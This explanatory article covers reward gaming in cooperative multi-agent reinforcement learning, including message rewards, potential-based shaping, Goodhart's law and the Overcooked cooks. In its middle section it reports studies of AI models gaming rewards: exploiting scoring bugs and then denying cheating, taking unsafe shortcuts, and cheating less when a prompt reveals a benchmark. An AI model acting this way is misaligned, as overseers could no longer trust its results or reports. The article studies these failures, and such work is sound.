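# Reward gaming in cooperative learning agents and the incentives to communicate

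## Why designers reward messages, and what can go wrong

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts on them, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward. Many teams have a channel for sending each other messages, and designers often add a separate reward for using it because the team's final result reveals very little about which message helped. But designers can reward only what a program can measure, such as a change in a teammate's behaviour, and agents can learn to produce whatever is measured without communicating anything useful.

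### Teams with partial views

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets out for newcomers. The world has a true state that no agent sees in full. At each step every agent receives an observation of its own, and all of them act at the same moment, each relying only on its own history. Their combined action moves the world to a new state and produces a single number, the joint reward. The team return is the sum of these rewards over an episode,

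G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less (a γ of 1 gives a plain total). It is the usual stand-in for what the designer wants.

Finding the best policy is much harder when each agent sees only part of the state. A single decision-maker that sees the whole state can compute its best policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Amato notes that the worst case for a Dec-POMDP is essentially doubly exponential. Each agent needs a response to every history it might observe, and those responses have to fit those of teammates whose histories it cannot see.

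A message channel can remove much of this difficulty. If messages are instant, noiseless and unpenalized, every agent does best by broadcasting its observations at every step, and the team can then act as one centrally controlled agent would. In practice, agents usually have too much to share, and in some models each message reduces the reward, so they have to learn what to say, when and to whom.

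Messages also affect rewards less directly than other actions do. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes environment actions, which directly affect the state and the rewards, from communication actions, which change only what another agent observes. A message from one agent (the speaker) can therefore raise the team return only if it changes how the agent that receives it (the listener) acts.

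### What communication is for

Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, take their account of good communication from the philosopher Paul Grice. The speaker tries to be informative and relevant, and the listener assumes that the speaker is doing so. By this standard, a good message in a cooperative team gives the listener true information that it lacks and that is relevant to its choice, so that the joint decision improves. If a searcher truthfully reports the colour of the walls, its partner learns something new, but the report doesn't help if the colour is irrelevant to where they should dig.

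Designers often also want messages that outsiders can understand, which the team return does not measure. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes emergent communication as a process in which agents develop their own protocol during training, using neural networks to produce and interpret messages that maximise returns. Any code that works between those networks will do, so a new teammate or a human supervisor may not understand it. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), which deals with factories, favours natural language for the practical reason that a supervisor can read the messages without decoding them. It also cites work by Toquebiau and colleagues, who trained agents to produce and interpret human-defined descriptions of what they observed and found that these agents coped better with unfamiliar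 partners than agents with invented protocols did.

### Why agents learn communication poorly from the team return

Agents learn to communicate slowly when the team return is their only reward, even in a very small environment. In principle that return should be enough, because a helpful message raises it and the speaker learns to send the message again. One task used by Eccles and colleagues shows why learning is slow. The speaker sees a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols. The listener sees a different digit, receives the symbol, and must choose the sum of the two digits from 19 possible answers. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if the answer is right and nothing otherwise.

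At the start no symbol means anything. A listener that reads its own digit perfectly and ignores the channel will be right about one time in ten. If the speaker happens to settle on a symbol for "seven", it gains nothing until the listener happens to add seven on receiving that symbol, and the listener has no reason to do so until the speaker is consistent. Each has to find its half of the convention by chance while the other is still changing. Longer tasks are harder still, because the reward may arrive only at the end, after dozens of moves and messages by several agents, as one number that does not show which of them deserve the credit.

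Agents can also settle into a stable failure in which the speaker sends random symbols, the listener ignores them, and neither can do better by changing alone. Eccles and colleagues explain why slightly meaningful messages may not upset this arrangement. A listener might have to choose between two doors, with treasure behind the left one 70 per cent of the time. If the speaker's messages carry only a little information, they might shift those odds to 65 or 75 per cent. The left door is still the better choice in both cases, so the listener loses nothing by ignoring the message, and the speaker gets no feedback that it was improving. Designers make this worse when they reward randomness to keep agents exploring, because the bonus pushes the speaker back towards random symbols. In experiments by Eccles and colleagues, agents often failed to use the channel at all, although those that started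 using it meaningfully went on to find at least a locally optimal protocol.

Designers can get around this problem by passing the training signal backwards through the channel, from the listener's network into the speaker's, so that the speaker learns directly how each message should have differed. Amato describes an influential method of this type, DIAL, which did better in its designers' experiments than a version that learned messages from reward alone. Eccles and colleagues object that such training in effect treats several agents as one. This training also requires access to the agents' internals, which a designer of independent agents may not have.

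The other way is to add a message reward, meaning any reward, bonus or penalty attached to what an agent says, on top of the team return. The agent then learns from

total reward = team reward + β × message reward

where β sets how much the message reward counts. The bonus can arrive at once, for each message, which makes it a far richer learning signal than a team return at the end of the episode. The price is that the agent now has two things to maximise, and the designer wants only one of them.

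### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A message reward is an example of a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that agents learn to raise in place of the intended goal. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write r\* for the true objective and r̃ for the proxy, and call the difference r\* − r̃ the proxy gap. A constant gap would be harmless, but if the proxy ranks two outcomes in the wrong order, an agent gains by choosing the worse one. This may hardly matter early in training, since a high proxy score usually goes with good work. Hard optimisation then leads the agent to unusual behaviour that nobody considered when choosing the proxy, and this behaviour can score well on the proxy while serving the true objective poorly.

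Economists saw the same pattern in monetary policy. In a 1975 article on the United Kingdom, Charles Goodhart wrote that a regularity found in past data is liable to break down once policymakers use it "for control purposes." The popular wording of Goodhart's law comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a car dealer that pays its staff by the number of cars sold gives them a reason to sell cars at a loss.

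In machine learning the corresponding term is specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. Reward hacking is specification gaming by a trained agent, in which the proxy reward rises while the true objective falls or stays the same. Neither term implies that the learning algorithm has malfunctioned. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, the algorithm's task is to find behaviour that earns a high reward, and exploiting a loophole does that. The fault is in the specification, and a stronger algorithm is more likely to expose it.

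The best-known example of reward gaming involves a single agent. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for progress round it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and travelled the wrong way round the track, but the agent still scored 20 per cent higher on average than human players.

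Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps towards a goal, and note that such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they take a particular mathematical form. Most message rewards similarly reward a step towards a good joint decision, so an agent may get more reward by repeating that step than by reaching the decision.

Language models do this too. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts a set of small safety test worlds, including a boat race, into text. In the race, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini kept moving between two squares, stepping on and off a single rewarded tile, even after describing the back-and-forth movement in its reasoning. But it averaged only 9.4 points on the visible reward, while a Qwen model that completed laps averaged 24.1. In a clearer case from another world, GPT-5-mini took a hazardous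 shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present, and averaged 28.1 on the visible reward but 13.4 on a hidden score that counted safety. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the visible reward, the gap between the two scores widened.

Frontier models have behaved similarly on realistic work. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models exploited bugs in the scoring code, although they disavowed cheating when asked about it. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted optional shortcuts in data-modelling tasks and found reward hacking in 57.1 per cent of runs by seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Telling the agents not to use such shortcuts lowered the rate by only about six percentage points.

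Newer models game rewards less, at least in some tests. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) found confirmed exploits in 73 per cent of the coding tasks passed by Anthropic's Fable 5, 11 per cent of those passed by Fable 5.1 and none of those passed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though the test conditions were not identical across models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (November 2026), put Fable 5.2's cheating rate at around 10 per cent on a benchmark still in development. In one of the benchmark's environments, the rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark, so a low rate in tests may partly reflect the model recognising that it is being tested.

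### What a message reward can measure

A designer who rewards messages has to choose where to take the measurement. There are five main options between the speaker and the team's result.

| Quantity | How a designer can compute it | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | Count the messages or the symbols in them. | An agent can raise the count by repeating itself, whatever the messages contain. |
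| Dependence on what the speaker saw (positive signalling) | Estimate how much the speaker's history x reduces uncertainty about its message m: H(m) − H(m given x). | The message may concern something irrelevant, or reach a listener that ignores it. |
| Change in the listener's action (positive listening) | Compare the listener's action probabilities with and without the message. | The new action may be worse than the old one. |
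| Change in the listener's belief | Compare the probabilities that the listener gives to the possible answers before and after the message. | The new belief may be false, or true and of no use for any decision. |
| The listener's success | Score the listener's answer or the team's result after the message. | The listener may have succeeded without the message, or because the speaker did the work for it. |

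In the formula for positive signalling, H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is highest when all messages are equally likely and zero when only one is possible. The formula therefore gives a large value when a speaker uses many different messages overall but chooses predictably in any given situation. To compare probability distributions over the listener's action, designers usually use the KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. They call the result causal influence.

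The measures lower in the table are closer to what the designer wants, but they bring back the difficulties that made a message reward attractive. A program can count symbols as soon as an agent sends them, whereas the listener's success may come late and depend on much besides the message. Lowe and colleagues point out that when one learning method earns a higher return than another, its agents may simply have learned to act better, without communicating any better. The listener's success also doesn't measure whether people can understand the messages, since a private code can produce it as well as plain English can.

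Eccles and colleagues rewarded positive signalling and positive listening, but wrote that most policies that maximise these bonuses do not lead to high reward. Much of what a speaker knows is irrelevant to the task, and most ways of making a listener's actions depend on messages are harmful, especially while the speaker has no good protocol. They intended the bonuses only to get agents to start using the channel, so that the agents could then learn a useful protocol from the team return. This plan depends on the team return outweighing the bonus wherever the two conflict, which the bonus does not guarantee.

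## When an added reward changes the best behaviour

A message reward is harmless if the behaviour that earns the most total reward still gives the team its highest return on the task. This depends on how large the message reward is and, more importantly, on what it is given for.

### A scout that can talk or work

A scout and a collector play an episode of ten steps. In each step, the scout either sends a message or does work worth 0.1 to the team. The collector must choose between two sites, one of which is empty, and guessing gives it an expected payoff of 0.5. The scout knows the right site, and a single message naming it raises the collector's payoff to 1. There is no discounting (γ = 1).

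If the scout never speaks, the team earns 1 from the scout's work and 0.5 from the collector's guess, for a total of 1.5. If the scout sends the message once and works for the other nine steps, the team earns 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, the best possible return. Each repetition after that reduces the earnings from work by 0.1 and gives the collector no new information.

Now suppose the designer pays the scout a bonus b for every message. If the scout names the right site once and sends k messages altogether, its total reward is

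(2 − 0.1k) + bk = 2 + (b − 0.1)k

Every extra message lowers this total when b is below 0.1, so the scout does best by speaking once. Above 0.1, every extra message raises the total, and the scout does best by talking for all ten steps.

| Messages sent | Team return | Scout's total with b = 0.05 | Scout's total with b = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.95 | 2.02 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.12 |
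| 10 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

With the larger bonus, the team return falls to 1.0, below the 1.5 the team would have earned without communication.

Keeping b below 0.1 would prevent endless talking, but it defeats much of the bonus's purpose, which is to get the scout talking before the collector has learned to respond. While the collector ignores messages, each one loses 0.1 of work and achieves nothing, so talking increases the scout's reward only if b exceeds 0.1, the same threshold as before. Any flat bonus large enough to make the scout talk to a collector that ignores it will therefore also make the scout talk endlessly to one that listens. A smaller bonus still reduces the reward lost by trying out messages, and a designer can withdraw a larger one partway through training, but then has to judge when.

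Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give two single-agent examples of the same problem. A robot footballer rewarded for touching the ball as well as for scoring can collect more reward from repeated touches than from a goal. An agent rewarded for balancing on a bicycle may ride in circles if turning towards its destination risks a fall.

### Paying for a change of state

There is a type of added reward that leaves the best behaviour alone, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out its form. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number, for example a higher one the closer the agent is to its goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

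F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses when it moves back. Without discounting, the extra rewards over an episode of N steps are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to the last potential minus the first. An agent that goes round in a circle therefore gains no added reward overall. With discounting, the total is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot affect its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy does not change.

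*Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that the condition is also necessary when the designer knows nothing more about the environment, because any other added reward (apart from a simple rescaling) may then make a worse policy optimal. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of shaping to rewards that did not meet the condition.

In the scout's case, let Φ be c times the probability that the collector gives to the right site. This probability starts at 0.5. The first message raises it to 1 and earns the scout 0.5c. A second message leaves it at 1, so it earns the scout nothing and still takes 0.1 of work. The scout no longer gains by repeating itself, however large c is.

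The minus sign is essential because it stops the scout from gaining reward by repeatedly misleading and correcting the collector. A designer might reward improvements in the collector's belief but ignore declines, since punishing mistakes seems likely to discourage the scout from speaking. If the collector believes whatever it last heard, the scout could then collect bonuses by alternating between the wrong site and the right one. Five false messages, each followed by a correction, would move the collector's probability from 0 to 1 five times. With c = 0.5, the scout would earn 2.5 in bonuses and 1.0 from the team, compared with a total of 2.15 for telling the truth once. Under potential-based shaping, the scout loses as much from each false message as it can regain by correcting it.

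### The payment at the end of an episode

Most training takes place in episodes that end, and in these the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not disappear. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a real reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no real reward and a potential of 1,000. From a state of zero potential, moving to the first earns 100 + 10γ and moving to the second earns 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the state with no real reward whenever γ is above 10/99.

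A scout under the same kind of shaping is still rewarded for whatever the collector believes at the end. This is harmless if Φ covers only the collector's belief about the right site. But suppose Φ covers ten facts about the sites, only one of which matters, and equals 0.3 times the sum of the probabilities that the collector gives to the true answers. If the collector starts with a probability of 0.5 on each, every new fact adds 0.15 to the scout's reward, more than the 0.1 it could have added to the team return by working. The scout therefore spends the whole episode reporting the ten facts, and although it no longer repeats itself, the team return is again 1.0.

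The added reward also doesn't depend on how the scout produced the belief. Suppose the designer can't check the truth during training and sets Φ to c times the collector's confidence, which is the highest probability it assigns to any site. A scout with no information about which site is right can then name one at random. The collector becomes certain, its expected payoff remains 0.5, and the scout receives an added reward of 0.5c. For any c above 0.2, this gives the scout more reward than working, although it lowers the team return from 1.5 to 1.4.

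Grześ shows that setting the potential to zero in the state where the episode ends fixes this, provided it is also done when the episode ends only because time has run out. The last step then subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up. An earlier proposal set the last shaping reward to zero, but that isn't enough, because differences in potential one step earlier can distort the choice in the same way. With the final potential set to zero, the scout's shaping rewards always add up to −Φ(s₀), whether it tells the truth, guesses, recites ten facts or stays silent.

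The remaining difference is in timing. The scout gets a reward as soon as its message improves the collector's belief, and loses it at the end, when the collector's higher payoff arrives. This can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best.

### What shaping can do for a team

In a team, the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, so the guarantee has to concern Nash equilibria. A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, however many of the agents receive it. The proof again uses the telescoping sum to show that, if the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping shifts the return of all of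 an agent's policies by the same amount, so its best response stays the same.

They tested this on a game with two agents. The first agent can take a safe route worth 9, or lead them both to a state where they earn 10 if they choose the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Over 100 runs, agents without shaping ended up coordinating on the best outcome 72 per cent of the time. This rose to 100 per cent with a potential that favoured coordination, and fell to zero with one that favoured a mismatch. In that last case the agents settled on the safe route, because a mismatch was still not an equilibrium.

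Devlin and Kudenko also tried a bonus that was not potential-based, giving 10 for entering the risky state and 30 for entering the mismatch. An agent could receive 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 by failing to coordinate and 10 + 10 = 20 by coordinating, and the agents learned not to coordinate. Grześ obtained a new equilibrium at the mismatch even with potential-based shaping, by ending the game there and leaving that state with a large potential.

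The theorem means that potential-based shaping cannot remove any equilibrium, including those in which agents fail to communicate. The scout's team has an equilibrium of the kind that Eccles and colleagues described, in which the scout works for all ten steps and the collector ignores the channel. Shaping also gives the scout no learning signal there, since messages don't change the beliefs of a collector that ignores them. A bonus that removes this equilibrium has to alter the game, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

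Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko show that shaping affects a learner in the same way as changing its initial estimates of how good each state is. A helpful potential makes the agents more likely to explore in a useful direction, but a poor one can lead them away from the best outcome, as in the game above.

A designer should check two assumptions before applying these results to beliefs. Devlin and Kudenko proved their results for agents that see the full state, and expected similar results when the potential depends on partial observations. Their proof also assumes a fixed potential, a limitation of existing work that Devlin and Kudenko (2012) point out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. A collector interprets messages differently as it learns, so a potential based on its beliefs changes too. Grześ notes that learning with a changing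 potential is possible under fairly mild conditions. The sum still telescopes, for example, if the program records a state's potential on arrival and subtracts that same number on departure.

Some designers let the agents learn the added reward themselves. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, Akella (2025) gave each of three agents a network that learned its own shaping reward, without restricting it to a difference in potential. The agents had to spread out over three landmarks, and they earned −24.2 on average, no better than the −23.2 earned by independent learners without the network. A centrally trained team earned much more, 1.9, yet covered fewer landmarks than either group, so doing better on this local measure did not mean earning a higher team reward. The evidence is thin, because the study used one environment and three training runs per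 method.

### Robots that choose between exploring and sharing maps

In *Investigating the Impact of Communication-Induced Action Space on Exploration of Unknown Environments*, Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues (2024) gave four simulated robots a choice much like the scout's. At each step a robot could move, stay still, or use the step to communicate, which merged its map with those of other robots in its network. The researchers compared four reward functions, none of which gave a flat bonus for each exchange.

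The baseline rewarded exploration but not communication. The second version added a communication reward equal to the number of map cells a robot gained from an exchange, divided by the number still unknown. An exchange that brought no new cells earned no reward, so robots could not gain by sending the same map twice. The third version multiplied this reward by a factor that depended on the cells gained in the previous step. In the fourth, the factor grew with how much the robot had discovered since it last communicated with each partner.

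The fourth version also divided the number of cells gained by nine, the most that one step of exploration could reveal, instead of by the number of cells still unknown. This greatly increased the reward for communicating. If an exchange adds 90 cells while 2,000 are still unknown, the reward is 0.045 in the second version and at least 8 in the fourth. The reward for a step of exploration is at most 1.

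| Reward for communication | Mean steps to explore an arena | Information shared | Arenas successfully explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 557 | 475.5 | 60% |
| Map knowledge gained | 487 | 489.7 | 64% |
| The same, weighted by gains in the previous step | 511 | 0 | 79% |
| The same, weighted by discoveries since the last exchange, with a larger scale | 454 | 574.4 | 86% |

The fourth version did best across the 100 test arenas. But the amount of information robots shared did not reliably predict the team's success. Robots that earned nothing for communicating shared almost as much as those on the second reward function, and robots on the third shared nothing yet explored more arenas than either. Calzolari and colleagues also dropped two penalties from the fourth version, so its advantage may not come from the communication reward alone. In a more realistic simulator, the fourth version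 gave the best coverage from two of four sets of starting positions and did worse than the baseline from the other two.

Calzolari and colleagues reported no reward gaming. Their reward avoids the scout's simplest exploit because a robot can discover a given cell only once. The knowledge that earns the reward is also close to the task's goal of completing the map.

### Which proxies are safe to improve

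Potential-based shaping protects the best policy, but trained agents often stop short of the best policy. A designer might therefore want a stronger assurance, that no improvement on the proxy can ever make the true result worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two available policies π and π′ such that

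J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward form an unhackable pair if no switch from one policy to another raises the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may give two policies the same expected return even when one is truly better.

By this standard even the small bonus of 0.05 is hackable, although it leaves the scout's best policy unchanged. A scout that went from silence to six messages would raise its total reward from 1.5 to 1.7 while lowering the team return from 1.5 to 1.4. Further training should correct this, but training may stop too early.

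The main result of Skalse and colleagues is that unhackable proxies hardly exist. It applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and sets of policies that contain an open set. Roughly, such a set includes some policy and every slight variation of its action probabilities. Under these conditions, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the set identically or one of them gives all those policies the same value. The result also holds for the set of nearly optimal policies and the set of nearly deterministic ones, because both contain an open set.

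Policies that involve chance can make an unhackable proxy hackable. Suppose a proxy gives a reward of 1 if the scout sends exactly one message and 0 otherwise. If the scout can only choose a fixed number of messages from 0 to 10, this proxy is unhackable, because the only choice it rewards is the best one. But a scout could also send one message and then toss a coin to decide whether to spend the remaining nine steps working or talking. Its expected proxy reward is 0.5 and its expected team return is 1.45. A scout that always sends two messages has a proxy reward of 0 and a team return of 1.8, so the proxy ranks the coin-tossing scout higher even though its expected team return is lower.

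Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of policies, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not rank the policies identically to the true reward, as long as at least two policies in the set lead to different patterns of behaviour. When policies may choose actions at random, however, the designer is left with rewards that rank policies exactly as the team return does. Potential-based shaping with the final potential set to zero preserves this ranking because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount.

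Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may be too strict for practical use, because it counts a pair as hackable even if training would never reach the offending policies. They also stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking, and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which hacking occurred in five of nine settings.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) is more permissive. It starts from a reference policy and calls a reward a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that policy encounters. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, reward hacking occurs when the best policy for the proxy earns a lower true return than the reference policy. If the reference is a scout that sends at most one message, the scout's reward with a bonus of 0.12 is almost the same as the team's at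 every step. Yet the best policy for that reward earns the team only 1.0, less than the reference policy could ever earn. With a bonus of 0.05, the best policy earns 1.9, which does not count as hacking. This definition matches the designer's interests better, provided that training reaches the best policy.

A designer could also stop training early. As the scout learns to speak, the team return first rises from 1.5 to 1.9 and then falls with every extra message, so stopping at the peak would give the best result. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove something similar for much more capable agents. Under their conditions, limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. The right amount is hard to find. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that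 nobody can locate in advance the point at which a proxy fails. The designer of the scout's team can calculate that point only because the true value of every message is known.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Goodhart's law covers several different failures, and they call for different repairs. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of selecting on a noisy measure. Suppose a designer tests many messages and keeps the one that seemed to help the collector most. Part of its high score is probably luck. If the real differences between messages and the random errors follow bell curves of equal width, the winner's true advantage over the average will be about half of what the designer measured. Running more test episodes reduces this problem, but not the other variants of Goodhart.

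In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the measure into a range where its relationship with the goal no longer holds. Suppose that, among scouts that send either no message or one, those that send one have teams that perform better. A designer who sees only such scouts might reasonably conclude that messages are good and add a bonus for them. The bonus then produces a scout that sends ten messages, which is outside the range the designer observed.

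Causal Goodhart arises when a measure is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Teams in rich territory may exchange more messages simply because they have more finds to report. Rewarding agents for messages will produce more messages, but it won't increase the amount there is to find.

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own aims adapts to the measure. If a designer rewards both agents whenever a message changes the collector's direction, the collector can set off towards the wrong site on purpose so that the scout can redirect it. The measurement is accurate, because the message did change the collector's direction, and a more precise estimate would only make the trick more reliable.

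### Private rewards and cheap talk

It also matters who receives the message reward. If every team member gets the same bonus, their interests remain identical, although those interests may no longer match the designer's. If only the scout gets it, the scout's and collector's interests differ. In the original example, they differ over how the scout spends its time. The scout is better off talking for ten steps, while the collector gains if the scout works for nine of them. The scout still has no reason to lie unless its private reward depends on what the collector does.

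Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed this situation for what economists call cheap talk, messages that can be sent without penalty and that the receiver cannot check. In their standard example, adapted to the scout and collector, the prize is equally likely to be anywhere on a road of length 1. Only the scout knows its location t, and the collector has to choose a point a on the road. The team's reward is −(a − t)², the negative of the squared distance between the two points. With this reward alone, the scout can report t exactly and the collector can go there.

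Now let the designer encourage influential messages by paying the scout 2d for each unit of distance that the collector travels from its starting point at 0. The scout's reward becomes

−(a − t)² + 2da = −(a − t − d)² + 2dt + d²

The last two terms don't depend on where the collector goes, so the scout wants it to stop at t + d, always a distance d beyond the prize. This is the bias in Crawford and Sobel's example, and it means an exact report can no longer be part of an equilibrium. If the collector took reports at face value, the scout would exaggerate, and a collector that knew this would discount them.

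In any equilibrium, the scout can tell the collector only which of several stretches of road contains the prize, and a larger bias allows fewer stretches. With d = 0.1, the scout can at most say whether the prize lies before or after the point 0.3. The collector then goes to the middle of that stretch, and its average squared error is about 0.031, compared with 0 for exact reports and 0.083 with no communication. Once the reward for influencing the collector raises d to 0.25, no informative equilibrium is left, and it is rational for the collector to ignore every message.

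These results describe agents that have fully adapted to each other, which may take learning agents a long time. Until then, a collector that trusts the scout will overshoot by d each time, except near the end of the road. With d = 0.1, the squared error is only 0.01, about a third of the error in the best equilibrium. The reward could therefore look fairly harmless in a test early in training, before the collector learns to distrust the reports and the scout loses the ability to give precise ones.

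## Two cooks rewarded for the wrong soup

Agents can game an intermediate reward without exchanging messages. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) trained pairs of simulated cooks that learned to serve worthless soup because one of their bonuses rewarded picking up any cooked soup. The cooks had no communication channel, which makes it easier to separate the choice of what to reward from the choice of which agent receives the reward. Designers also face both choices when they reward messages.

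### A kitchen that needs two cooks

The experiment uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, introduced in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019). Players put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 time steps, transfer it to a dish and serve it for a reward of 20. In the Forced Coordination layout, a counter divides the kitchen, with the ingredients and dishes on one side and the pots and serving area on the other (*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026). One agent therefore has to be the supplier, who passes onions and dishes across the counter, and the other has to be the cook.

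The agents learn very little from the delivery reward alone. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) notes that random play rarely produces the necessary handovers. When Urgun and Gungor trained agents on deliveries alone, the average return was 0.0.

The simulator therefore has built-in bonuses for steps along the way: 3 for placing an ingredient in a pot, 3 for picking up a dish when it is useful, and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. Each bonus goes to the agent that performs the action. Urgun and Gungor's agents learned from

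agent's reward = delivery reward ÷ 2 + the agent's own bonuses

and the learning algorithm kept the two agents' rewards separate. Carroll and colleagues had reduced their bonuses to zero over the course of training, but this formula has no such schedule.

### Why one onion was enough

In the version of the simulator that Urgun and Gungor used, a cook can start cooking before the recipe is complete. Only a three-onion soup earns the delivery reward, but the bonus for picking up a soup doesn't depend on what is in it. After training five pairs of agents with the built-in bonuses, Urgun and Gungor ran them for 150 episodes of 400 steps each. The pairs delivered 407 soups, all invalid, and 386 of those contained a single onion.

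The cook's rewards help to explain this. For a one-onion soup, it gets 3 for the onion and 5 for the pickup, a total of 8. For a correct soup, it gets 9 for the onions, 5 for the pickup and 10 as its half of the delivery reward, a total of 24, which is also 8 per onion. A cook that gets few onions from its partner therefore loses nothing by cooking each one as it arrives, and it collects the bonuses sooner. Serving a one-onion soup earns no reward, but it frees the cook's hands for the next soup.

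The bonuses made one-onion soup an easy way to earn some reward early on, and the agents never progressed beyond it. It may not have been the best possible behaviour even with the bonuses. Every soup takes time to cook and needs a dish, so a cook with plenty of onions would still do better to fill the pot.

### Who gets the credit

The bonuses also misallocated credit. The cook earned 3 for putting an onion in the pot, while the supplier earned nothing for passing it over. The supplier could earn the dish bonus, since the dishes were on its side, but that gave it no direct reason to hand over three onions.

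Urgun and Gungor tested this fault separately by dividing every bonus equally between the two agents, a version they call the manual reward. The same events earned the same bonuses, so any given behaviour earned the pair the same total as before. The average return was 65.6 with shared credit and 0.4 when the acting agent kept the whole bonus.

The supplier would have received 10 from every correct delivery in either case, but only after it had passed over three onions and a dish and the cook had used them correctly. This almost never happens early in training, so the supplier's learning signal doesn't reinforce handovers, and the supplier doesn't learn to cooperate. With shared credit, it earns 1.5 as soon as the cook puts an onion from the supplier in the pot.

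Sharing the bonuses did not correct the recipe fault. Agents with the manual reward still served 1.20 invalid soups per episode, because both now received the bonus for the pickup. An algorithm that trained the agents on their combined reward would have the same problem. The way the designer had divided the bonuses would no longer matter, but the combined reward would still include the bonus for an invalid soup.

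Credit allocation can also affect agents that understand the payoffs in advance. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave language models a choice between a local task worth 0.35 to them and paying a fee k to uncover a hazard that threatened a partner. Uncovering it led to a team success worth 1, of which the model received a share α. Its private gain from helping was

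α − 0.35 − k

With a fee of 0.1, helping raised the model's payoff only if its share was above 0.45, although the total value of success did not depend on the split. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was 0.05 below this break-even point and always helped when it was 0.05 above. Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 97.9 per cent of the decisions in which helping reduced its own payoff, even though it had identified the payoffs correctly. In its explanations, it sometimes put protecting the partner first. A smaller share can therefore stop a language model from helping if the model follows its assigned payoff closely, but it doesn't stop every model.

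### Repairing the reward

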